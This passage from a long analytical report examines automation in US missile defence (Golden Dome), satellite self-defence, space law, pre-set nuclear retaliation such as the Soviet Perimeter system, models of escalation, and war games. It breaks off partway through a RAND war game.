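Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* reports that Guetlein said all the companies would advance past the first gate, although he had not yet seen the results. Flight tests are due to start in 2027. The Space Force wants an "initial capability" in 2028, but its competition plan schedules no interceptions before June 2029. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that each team that passes the second gate will receive $126 million, and the first to pass will receive another $40 million.

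The Pentagon has not decided whether to produce any interceptors. Guetlein maintains that the physics is proven and that the open question is whether the interceptors are affordable in large numbers. His critics mostly agree that this is the question, but doubt that they are affordable. Funding is also uncertain. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the next large instalment was unlikely. Guetlein's deputy said in November that work was continuing on funds already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). The same month, a former defence official warned that the programme might not outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

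### A dial "from none to fully automated"

Guetlein also said in August that he wants operators to be able to choose the degree of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to move towards full automation as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. These options would cover all of Golden Dome, including Patriot batteries and Aegis, and resemble the range of modes an Aegis captain already has.

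Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that Golden Dome's command and control must be fully autonomous (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, has argued for an automated network that responds in milliseconds instead of isolated systems that wait for human decisions (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

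Two of the companies developing orbital interceptors have taken opposite sides on human control of other weapons. Anduril's chief executive has stressed that the operator makes the final call, while a Lockheed Martin director has stressed that there is too little time for one. The case for supervision is that an officer may know things an infrared sensor cannot measure, such as whether a country announced a test that morning. But an officer who knows about a test beforehand can take it into account when choosing the setting, and there may be no time to raise it during the missile's burn.

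The number of boost-phase interceptors in orbit limits how far operators can reduce automation. Suppose the Pentagon buys just enough of them for fully automatic fire. If operators then take 30 seconds to decide, each interceptor's reach falls, and on the simple model only 59 per cent as many are in range of any launch. An officer under attack would have to choose between exercising judgement and having enough interceptors in range. For the manual settings to be usable, the Pentagon has to buy more interceptors, a decision it makes years earlier when it sets the size of the constellation.

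The other difficulty is deciding when to turn on full automation. Captain Galluch, the Aegis training commander, left automatic rules off unless he expected a fight. Golden Dome's stated priority is stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", and an attack meant to kill a country's leaders would probably come as a surprise. A boost-phase layer could stop it only if the automatic setting were already on in peacetime, when almost every rocket launched is harmless. The stage planned for 2028 relies mostly on existing defences, so this problem would arise later, if the interceptors go into production.

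### When a rocket launch looks like an attack

In its first minute, a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like one carrying a warhead, and sometimes the two rockets are nearly the same. Russia's Dnepr space launcher used the first two stages of the SS-18 ICBM and took off from the same silos, according to Stein and colleagues. A missile test is even harder to tell from an attack, because the missile is a real ICBM and only its target and payload differ.

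Rockets leave for orbit more than 250 times a year, and no country has ever fired an ICBM at another. Even a very accurate classifier would therefore raise mostly false alarms, as with the aircraft over the Gulf in 1988. Mistakenly shooting at one of these rockets could also be worse than mistakenly shooting at a missile, since some of the rockets carry astronauts.

Several clues help:

- **Launch site.** China's crewed rockets take off from Jiuquan, some 300 kilometres from the nearest of its new missile silos, and satellites can easily tell the two places apart. But mobile launchers can fire from many places.
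- **Heading.** A rocket flying away from the United States would normally be no threat to it. However, President Putin has suggested that Russia's new Sarmat missile could attack over the South Pole, so a defence designed to stop Sarmat could not ignore rockets flying south.
- **Advance notice.** Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, governments promise to announce missile and space launches beforehand. China and North Korea have not joined. An attacker could also announce a space launch and fire a missile instead.

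A rule that combined these clues could exempt most peaceful launches, and it should when tensions are low. But an attacker could try to make a launch look like one the rule exempts.

Stein and colleagues suggest that China could also imitate ICBM launches to deplete a constellation of interceptors that fires automatically. It could regularly launch cheap research rockets whose exhaust resembles that of an ICBM's first stage. The less time the system had to decide, the more likely it would be to mistake these rockets for ICBMs. The United States would then be destroying Chinese research rockets, which China could truthfully call an unprovoked attack.

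### Satellites that protect themselves

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons", which no American official had acknowledged before. A Space Force statement added that such capabilities serve both offence and defence and use "kinetic and non-kinetic means", according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms weapons deployed in orbit; China warns against space 'battlefield'* (2026). The statement did not specify the weapons. An analyst quoted in MundoNow's *US Confirms Space Weapons Deployment as China and Russia Respond* (2026) pointed out that they might only jam signals or might cause permanent damage. It is not publicly known whether any of them can act without an order.

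How much a satellite needs automatic defences depends on the threat. A spacecraft that approaches from 100 kilometres away at 10 metres a second takes nearly three hours to arrive, long enough to call an officer and even a foreign embassy. A missile launched from the ground can reach a low orbit in about ten minutes. An orbital interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second covers 500 kilometres in about two minutes, and a laser beam gives no warning.

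A satellite's mildest response to a threat is to move. In a low orbit, changing speed by one metre a second along the satellite's path shifts it by about 17 kilometres after one revolution, but by only 120 metres after two minutes, so avoiding a threat takes far less fuel if the satellite moves early. Starlink's satellites already steer around predicted collisions automatically, and few people object, because an unnecessary manoeuvre wastes a little fuel and harms nobody. Closing a shutter to protect a camera from a laser is similarly harmless.

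Jamming interferes with somebody else's spacecraft, but the interference usually ends when the transmitter stops, which makes a mistake easier to forgive. However, a satellite that loses its command link during a close approach may fail to turn away, so jamming could cause the collision it was meant to prevent. A laser can dazzle a sensor briefly or burn it out, and the crew on the ground may not know in advance which it will do.

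An escort satellite would stay near a valuable satellite and inspect, jam or ram anything that came too close. The obvious rule is a forbidden zone, say 50 kilometres across, but no government owns any part of an orbit, and others may lawfully pass through. Two escorts from rival countries could each treat the other as the intruder.

A navy can allow automatic fire at a missile but not at the aircraft that fired it, because they are separate objects and a rule could use speed to distinguish them. In orbit, the weapon and the craft that carries it may be the same object. A satellite that drifts closer might be a bomb, a camera or a repair craft. Destroying it would be interception if it were a bomb, but an unprovoked attack if it were either of the others. Speed would not show which it was, because all three could approach slowly.

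Public evidence for weapons of this kind is uneven:

| | Demonstrated | Reported or acknowledged, details unclear | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Destroyed its own satellites from a fighter (1985) and an Aegis cruiser (2008); inspects foreign satellites at close range | Orbital "space control weapons" | Boost-phase interceptors; orbital interceptors for use in space |
| China | Destroyed its own satellite from the ground (2007); towed a dead one to another orbit (2022) | Lasers on the ground; satellites able to attack others | None announced |
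| Russia | Fired a gun on an empty space station (1975); destroyed its own satellite from the ground (2021) | Lasers deployed with mobile missiles; a nuclear weapon for low orbit, which Russia denies developing | None announced |

The nearest thing to a precedent for an armed satellite that defends itself is the Soviet gun on the military station Salyut 3, meant to protect the station from American spacecraft. Controllers fired it by remote command after the crew had left. Russia's current laser, Peresvet, is on the ground and blinds reconnaissance satellites so that they cannot follow Russia's mobile missiles. Stein and colleagues think that Russia could easily use it against interceptors.

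In March 2025, Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-in-command, said five Chinese objects had manoeuvred around one another in space, which he called "dogfighting". A country would also practise close manoeuvring to prepare for repairing satellites, so the purpose of the activity is open to interpretation. None of the three countries has publicly demonstrated a satellite that selects and attacks another without human intervention.

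Orbital interceptors would add to these weapons even if the United States built them only to stop missiles. The American Physical Society study warns that their speed and manoeuvrability would make them potent anti-satellite weapons, possibly able to reach every orbit in use. China and Russia could not tell from an interceptor's hardware which targets its software allowed it to attack.

### Malfunction, debris or attack

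In March 2021 a Chinese military weather satellite, Yunhai 1-02, broke up. Five months passed before the astronomer Jonathan McDowell found evidence in American tracking data that a fragment of a Russian rocket launched in 1996 had probably hit it. If the satellite had broken up during a crisis, with an American satellite nearby, Chinese officers might reasonably have suspected an attack.

When a satellite stops transmitting, operators may at first be unable to tell why, because they cannot inspect it in person and the lost signal is the only symptom. It may have been hit by an object too small to track. Radars generally cannot follow objects smaller than about 10 centimetres in low orbit, yet an aluminium ball one centimetre across, hitting at 10 kilometres a second, carries as much energy as a small car at 36 kilometres an hour. Solar storms, software errors and worn-out batteries can also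 silence a satellite, as can jamming or a cyberattack.

These other causes are also much more common. Satellites fail every year, while no country is publicly known to have destroyed another country's satellite. An automatic rule that treated a lost signal as proof of attack would almost always be wrong in peacetime. In a war, an attack would be more likely, but an enemy would also have reason to disguise it as a malfunction, so a lost signal would be no better as evidence.

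Satellites that warn of nuclear attack are the most dangerous ones for an autonomous weapon to attack by mistake. They carry the infrared sensors that detect missile launches, and each nuclear power has only a small number of them. A government that suddenly loses one may fear that somebody has blinded it to hide a first strike, so an attack that kills nobody directly could still lead to a war that kills millions. The 2018 US nuclear policy review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine contains a similar condition for attacks that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces.

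The same sensors also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional war, so an enemy fighting such a war would have a reason to attack them. Golden Dome would add another reason, because its interceptors would need launch warnings to find their targets. In a 1971 agreement that does not include China, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. This safeguard depends on there being enough time to make contact before either side responds.

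### What space law restricts

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, does not mention autonomous weapons. Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not guns, lasers or interceptors. It also bans all weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Russian nuclear device that American officials describe would break the treaty once in orbit, whereas Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would not. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned such defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

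Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies international law, including the United Nations Charter, to everything states do in space. A state may therefore use force in orbit in self-defence, as it may at sea, if the force is necessary and proportionate. Shooting down an ICBM on its way to a city would easily meet both conditions. Destroying a satellite because it came within 50 kilometres of another would be much harder to justify, as approaching is not in itself an armed attack.

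Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from their government. This supervision means government control over companies, and it does not require a person to watch each shot. Under the article, a government could not escape responsibility by blaming the contractor or the software.

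Article IX requires states to act with due regard for the interests of others. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference must consult the others first. States cannot consult each other in the 45 seconds before an interceptor fires. A government could consult others about the rules before activating them, such as how close a foreign satellite may come, but the treaty sets no procedure or penalty, and military secrecy makes this unlikely.

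Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the United States would have to pay compensation if debris from one of its interceptors fell on a Canadian town, even if no one had been careless. Canada made a similar claim against the Soviet Union after the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. It is unsettled whether the convention also applies between countries at war.

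The rule is weaker for damage in space. A state is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible", and the convention does not define fault. If an automatic weapon worked exactly as designed but destroyed a foreign satellite by mistake, the satellite's owner would probably have to show that somebody was at fault in designing the weapon, writing its rules or switching it on, and the evidence for that would be in classified files.

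## Pre-set retaliation and the loss of judgement in a crisis

A government can order a counterattack in advance and let a sensor reading or an event trigger it. Such pre-set retaliation cannot stop the first attack, so the case for it is deterrence, since an enemy may be less likely to attack if nobody can call off the counterattack.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

Threats of nuclear retaliation are hard to believe, because carrying one out could destroy the country that made it. An enemy may expect any leaders who survive a first strike to reconsider. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that leaders can make such a threat believable by getting into a position where they "cannot fail to react".

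An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy knows that advancing further will lead to a fight. Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the enemy's position. When both sides want to avoid a fight, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other with the last chance to prevent it.

Cold War leaders made threats that sounded automatic. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in unison. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the western hemisphere would require a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Neither threat depended on a machine. Thomas Schelling thought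 Kennedy might have meant his threat, although it contradicted Kennedy's policy of responding in proportion to the provocation.

Schelling's argument holds only if the enemy understands what will set off the reply and can control its own forces. A commitment the enemy has never heard of cannot deter it. If one of the enemy's officers can trigger the reply by acting alone, the retaliation may punish a government that never chose to attack.

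A weaker kind of threat "leaves something to chance", as Schelling (1960) put it in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that enters a limited war, for example, creates a risk of general war that neither side fully controls. Even a small risk can deter. If p is the chance of general war, C what the enemy would lose in it and G what the enemy hopes to gain by attacking, the attack is a bad bet when:

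p × C > G

If an enemy would gain 10 by going ahead and lose 1,000 in a war, any chance of war above 1 per cent is enough to deter it. Threatening a chance of war is also safer than threatening certain war if the threat fails. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, a government that threatened certain war must either start one or admit to bluffing. In Schelling's example of a one-in-twenty chance of general war, the odds of escaping it are still nineteen to one.

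An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, applied Schelling's theory to the defence of Taiwan. Automatic weapons are poorly suited to creating the kind of risk Schelling described. That risk rises when the enemy attacks and falls when the enemy withdraws, which gives the enemy a reason to withdraw. The danger of a software fault may stay the same even if the enemy withdraws.

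Software is also harder to show to an enemy than a burnt bridge. A navy could announce that its uncrewed ships will fire on anything that crosses a certain line, but the other side could not check whether the rule was active or whether someone could still switch it off. The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out this difficulty in *When Speed Kills* (2019).

### What the leaders lose

Leaders who order retaliation in advance can no longer question the warning, ask whether the other government meant to attack, choose a smaller response or call off the attack. The Cuban missile crisis shows how much this can matter. On 23 October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, US aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. Four days later a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf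 Anderson.

Kennedy held back the strike. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. If a machine had carried out the agreed plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers over a shot that Khrushchev had not ordered, just as he was looking for a way to end the crisis. Kennedy did not know all of this at the time, but he knew that he could wait a day to find out more, and he lost little by waiting.

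### Perimeter and the people it kept

The Soviet Union came close to automatic nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which it developed so that a strike on its leaders could not prevent a reply. The fullest accounts are Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and an earlier book chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Together they give this sequence:

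1. During a crisis, the leadership sends a preliminary command. This connects the circuits that carry a launch order, which cannot work in peacetime, and authorises a reserve command post to act if certain conditions arise.
2. The reserve post loses contact with the leadership and with the General Staff, the military high command.
3. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, for example from the shaking of the ground.
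4. The reserve post issues a launch order, using its own codes.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their local crews.

Soviet forces rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). A command rocket flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. American intelligence at first saw only two unremarkable tests 40 minutes apart.

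Accounts differ about whether the people in the bunker had a decision to make at the fourth step. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. In Podvig's account, somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

The designers planned a fully automatic version, in which the command rockets would launch by themselves if the leadership had switched the system on and no order to stop arrived within a set time. The Soviet Union rejected this version, partly because it might have been impossible to stop once it was running. In the 1980s officials also discussed activating an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the enemy about it, but the idea won too little support. Podvig's account is probably the better one because it relies on Soviet documents, although he accepts that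 no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had.

The secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent. Moscow did not try to explain its command procedures to Washington, so American planners could not take the Soviet emphasis on retaliation into account. But the arrangement may have made Soviet leaders calmer. They were confident that enough missiles would survive to retaliate, so they did not need to launch on a warning alone. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

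The best argument for preparing retaliation in advance is that a leader who is sure of being able to reply later is freer to doubt the first alarm. This argument supports protected missiles, reserve command posts and several ways of sending an order, but it does not require the order itself to be automatic. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders could have chosen not to respond at all, and might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident.

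### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not show a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. A later inquiry reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

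Petrov drew on facts that the satellites could not measure. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before.

Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov is often credited with preventing one. The alarm seems to have gone automatically up to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. They were likely to send the preliminary command at most. A machine that retaliated on satellite data alone would have launched that night, but even a fully automatic Perimeter would not have, because it required real nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact.

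Other false alarms arose in similar ways. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training programme for a visiting party official without warning his superiors. The computer showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. During the American false alarms of June 1980, duty officers at some command centres had two sets of displays, one with data directly from certain sensors and one with NORAD's analysis, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). They could compare the two, an independent check of the kind that the crew of USS Vincennes lacked.

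Soviet officers found it easier to doubt the alarms because they knew their equipment was unreliable, which Podvig lists among the things that reduced the danger. Engineers can make false alarms rarer, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that an officer who has never seen a false alarm may be more likely to believe one.

### What exists and what people only fear

No government has acknowledged a system that retaliates against another state with no person involved, and there is no good public evidence of one.

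| System | Status | Who or what orders the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter (Soviet Union, then Russia) | Built; the automatic version was designed and rejected | Officers at a command post, in the best-supported account |
| American predelegation | Existed from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s | Military commanders who had lost contact with the president |
| North Korea's "automatic" strike | In law since 2022; no mechanism publicly confirmed | Unknown, possibly a designated official |
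| An American "dead hand" run by AI | Proposed in 2019 | A computer, following decisions made in advance |
| Automatic counterattack by ships, drones or satellites | Technically possible; none acknowledged | A computer, following a rule about the source of an attack |

Russia has kept Perimeter. A news agency report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* described the system as modernised but did not indicate that anyone had revived the automatic version. The United States gave the same task to people. Blair wrote that commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, much the same conditions as Perimeter's.

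North Korea's 2022 nuclear law requires a pre-planned strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, a Reuters analysis in Lincoln Daily News, reported that Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would take over if Kim Jong Un were killed.

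In May 2026 several outlets reported that North Korea had written an automatic strike into its constitution after American and Israeli attacks killed Iran's supreme leader. These reports need some care, because the clause that IBTimes UK quoted in *Launch to Whom?* is almost word for word the one from 2022. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026) claimed that the change removed the human from the chain of decision. But it also quotes the historian Andrei Lankov, who says that the officer who would have to launch the strike would now feel legally bound to do it. The article adds that South Korean intelligence did not specify whether any automatic trigger exists. North Korea published the constitution in November, and Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) lists stronger authority for Kim over nuclear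 forces among the constitution's main changes.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the American proposal in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, so a computer should detect an attack and direct a reply chosen beforehand. Their worry about time is reasonable, but a force that can survive the first strike gives a president more time and leaves the decision with the president. The older Doomsday Machine was a thought experiment by the strategist Herman Kahn about a device that would destroy all human life. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Kahn opposed building anything like it.

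Conventional counterattack is the more immediate possibility. Artillery radars already work out where a shell came from so that guns can fire back, and a warship's combat system can track the aircraft that launched a missile. A programmer could connect that information to a weapon without a technical breakthrough.

### When replies grow and when they die out

Suppose side A answers each attack with r₁ times its force, and side B with r₂ times. After one full exchange, in which each side has replied once, the size of the attack has changed by r₁ × r₂. After n exchanges:

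size = starting size × (r₁r₂)ⁿ

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of how any country behaves:

| A's reply (r₁) | B's reply (r₂) | Change per exchange | Size after five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2 times the start |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.59 times |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 times |

The violence grows if the product is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Schelling likewise wrote that a process of striking back in like fashion "may taper off, or it may explode". One side's restraint helps only if it outweighs the other's excess, as it does in the third row but not in the second.

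Two booksellers' pricing programs caused a harmless case of automatic escalation on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set the price of a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other's set it at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it climbed to more than $23 million before anybody intervened. Each rule looked sensible on its own, and the first even undercut the rival seller.

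Military replies could grow in the same way through misjudgement. Suppose each side means to answer with 0.9 times the force it received, but overestimates that force by a quarter. Each reply is then 1.125 times as strong as the attack before it. After five replies from each side, the attacks are more than three times as large as the first, although both sides believe they are showing restraint.

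The model leaves out some important factors. Weapons run out. With r at 1.2 on both sides, a destroyer with 96 launch tubes that opened with ten missiles could not complete its fifth salvo. Force is also hard to measure on one scale, because a nuclear weapon is not simply a larger conventional one. And r is unlikely to stay constant, because leaders become frightened, lose interest or reach a settlement.

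Automation affects that last assumption most. A machine can reply sooner than a person, even if it replies no more violently. If each reply takes a day, five exchanges of two replies each take ten days, and both governments have many chances to change course. If each reply takes two minutes, the exchanges are over in 20 minutes and r stays at whatever value the programmers chose. War games can test how far people and AI models actually escalate.

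In this model, a ship that shoots down a missile and does nothing else has replied to the attacker with r = 0, and the sequence ends unless the attacker starts another.

### How often a false trigger might start it

An exchange can also begin with an attack that never happened. Suppose 50 automatic systems are on alert through a 30-day crisis, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a day of firing at something by mistake. The chance of at least one false trigger is:

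1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(50 × 30) ≈ 14%

These numbers are invented too, since no navy publishes the real ones. Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one false trigger in 30 days |
|---|---|
| As above, nobody intervenes | 14% |
| People stop nine in ten | 1.5% |
| People stop one in three | 9.5% |
| The crisis makes errors ten times as likely | 78% |
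| Errors ten times as likely, people stop nine in ten | 14% |
| One shared fault affects all 50 systems together | 0.3%, but all 50 fire |

It may be optimistic to assume that people would stop nine errors in ten, since busy people in the flight simulator study caught only about a third. But Podvig describes a case in which people did better. In the mid-1970s a fault automatically ordered about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. All but one, or about 97 per cent, recognised the order as a mistake, and the remaining division went on alert.

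The calculation also treats the 50 systems as independent, which is doubtful if they run the same software or receive the same false track over a data link. A shared fault is less likely than at least one fault among 50 independent systems, but it would look much more like a deliberate attack.

A false trigger does not necessarily start a war. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed allies, and nobody retaliated. A mistake escalates only if it hits a rival who then responds. RAND, an American research organisation, listed a false reading by Russia's Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. That route requires a system that can launch without human oversight, and Podvig's evidence suggests Russia never put one into operation.

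### The flash war and the 2010 stock market crash

Some researchers fear that automatic weapons on two sides could react to each other faster than people could intervene, and start or escalate a war that neither government chose. They call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on American stock markets on 6 May 2010. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined rival swarms of armed drones close together in a crisis. Each swarm would have to respond within seconds or risk destruction, so one might attack after mistaking a reflection of the sun for a rocket's flame.

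Horowitz separated two dangers, the speed of the weapons and the loss of human control. Speed can lead a government to strike first because it fears losing quickly if it waits. Loss of control can keep a fight going after both governments want to end it. Scharre asked about the second danger in an interview with Rodriguez, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?"

The 2010 crash began with a person's decision to sell. An investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint inquiry by two American market regulators. The firm set the program's sales target at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the fast trading programs exchanged more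 than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The exchange's safeguard then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied and began to recover, although some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. The seller's program had followed its user's instructions, which limited volume but not price. A captain might similarly write a rule for a ship's weapons that leaves out a condition it turns out to need.

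The analogy with war fails in several ways, some of which make war look worse. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stop everybody in a market at once. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A missile takes minutes to arrive and costs a great deal, and a ship carries a limited number, whereas a trade takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. Firms also run their trading programs every day to make money, while a navy can leave its automatic rules off for months. The comparison is closest for jamming, cyberattacks and perhaps lasers, which act quickly and can be used repeatedly, and weakest for ships that exchange missiles over long distances.

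People disagree about whether a human in the loop would help. Defense One (2015) published an argument that a person can act as a "circuit breaker" and keep a single tragedy, such as the Vincennes shootdown, from becoming a catastrophe. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published a more sceptical view, that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides. Both are plausible. An officer can stop one side from retaliating, which ends the exchange if the other side's machines fire only in response to attacks, but not if they have a list of targets to work through.

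### Why automatic defence can calm a crisis

A captain who trusts the ship's defences can let a suspicious aircraft come closer. Without such defences, the captain may have to shoot first or risk losing the ship. Automatic interception can therefore reduce the pressure to strike first, one of the dangers that Altmann and Sauer associate with autonomous weapons.

Shooting down incoming weapons can also make restraint easier after an attack. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them. President Biden urged the Israeli prime minister to "take the win". Israel retaliated five days later with a small strike, and the exchange ended there for the time being. If the missiles had killed hundreds of people, Israeli leaders would have found it much harder to stop at that. This was a single case, and American pressure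 also played a part.

A very good defence can make a crisis more dangerous instead of calming it if it protects a whole country. China and Russia may fear that the United States could strike their nuclear forces first and rely on Golden Dome to stop the few missiles that survived. They would then have more reason to launch early in a crisis, or to build more missiles. A ship's gun with a range of 1,500 metres creates no such fear. The calming effect is therefore strongest for short-range weapons that can do little except stop an incoming attack.

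### Self-defence, reprisals and the Oil Platforms case

The United Nations Charter bans force between states but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The force used must be necessary to deal with the attack and proportionate to it. A strike meant to punish is a reprisal, and international law forbids armed reprisals in peacetime. Shooting down an incoming missile is plainly self-defence. Firing at the launcher may also be self-defence if it is about to fire again. Bombing a naval base a day later is much harder to justify unless further attacks are expected.

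The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied these tests to two American counterattacks in the Oil Platforms case, brought by Iran against the United States. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag. Three days later US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms that Washington said Iran was using for military purposes. On 14 April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine near Bahrain, and four days later US forces attacked two more groups of platforms as part of a larger operation against Iran's navy.

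In its 2003 judgment, the court held that neither attack on the platforms was lawful self-defence:

- **Who attacked.** The United States had to prove that Iran was responsible, and it failed to do so for either the missile or the mine. Other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching known Iranian ones, which the court found "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".
- **Whether Iran attacked the United States.** The court noted that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the Sea Isle City in particular.
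- **Necessity.** The United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had attacked one of them as a "target of opportunity".
- **Proportionality.** The 1988 operation was too large a response to the mining of one ship, which did not sink and lost none of its crew.

Iran still won no compensation, because the court found that the attacks had not breached the trade provision of the treaty on which Iran relied. The US State Department's legal adviser rejected the court's suggestion that an attack must reach a certain gravity before a state may defend itself. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the court had not explained how much proof it required. Judge Bruno Simma would have allowed limited defensive force against smaller attacks. Under any of these views, a state would still have to know who had attacked it.

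Navies give orders in advance whenever they write rules of engagement, and doing so is not unlawful in itself. But a counterattack ordered before the facts exist poses a serious problem, because necessity and proportionality depend on who fired, whether the attack is continuing and how much damage it did. The programmer would have to turn each of these into something a sensor can measure. A rule to fire back at a launcher that radar has seen fire, and that is preparing to fire again, comes fairly close to doing this, but a rule to strike a list of bases whenever a ship is hit does not.

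A government also remains legally responsible for the force its weapons use if it has announced that its reply is automatic and that the attacker alone has what Schelling called the "last clear chance" to prevent it. The laws of war do allow some reprisals, which are breaches of those laws intended to make an enemy return to them. Under customary law, however, reprisals must be a last resort, need a decision at the highest level of government and must end once the enemy complies.

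The United States had three days to gather evidence about the missile and four about the mine, but its evidence did not satisfy the court. A system set to launch missiles at Iran whenever an explosion damaged an American ship would have fired on 14 April 1988, before anyone had read the serial numbers on the mines.

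## What war games and experiments show about escalation

No war has yet involved large-scale fighting between autonomous weapons, so researchers look for evidence in war games. Players act for a government or a military in an invented crisis, and researchers record what they choose and why. A game can show how people might act under pressure, but it cannot predict what a particular government will do.

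### A Pacific war with machines on both sides

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports one such game, in which China, the United States and US allies such as Japan all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institution, has retold the game move by move:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This had little effect, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it.
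2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Their warships' missile defences were fully autonomous. China only watched.
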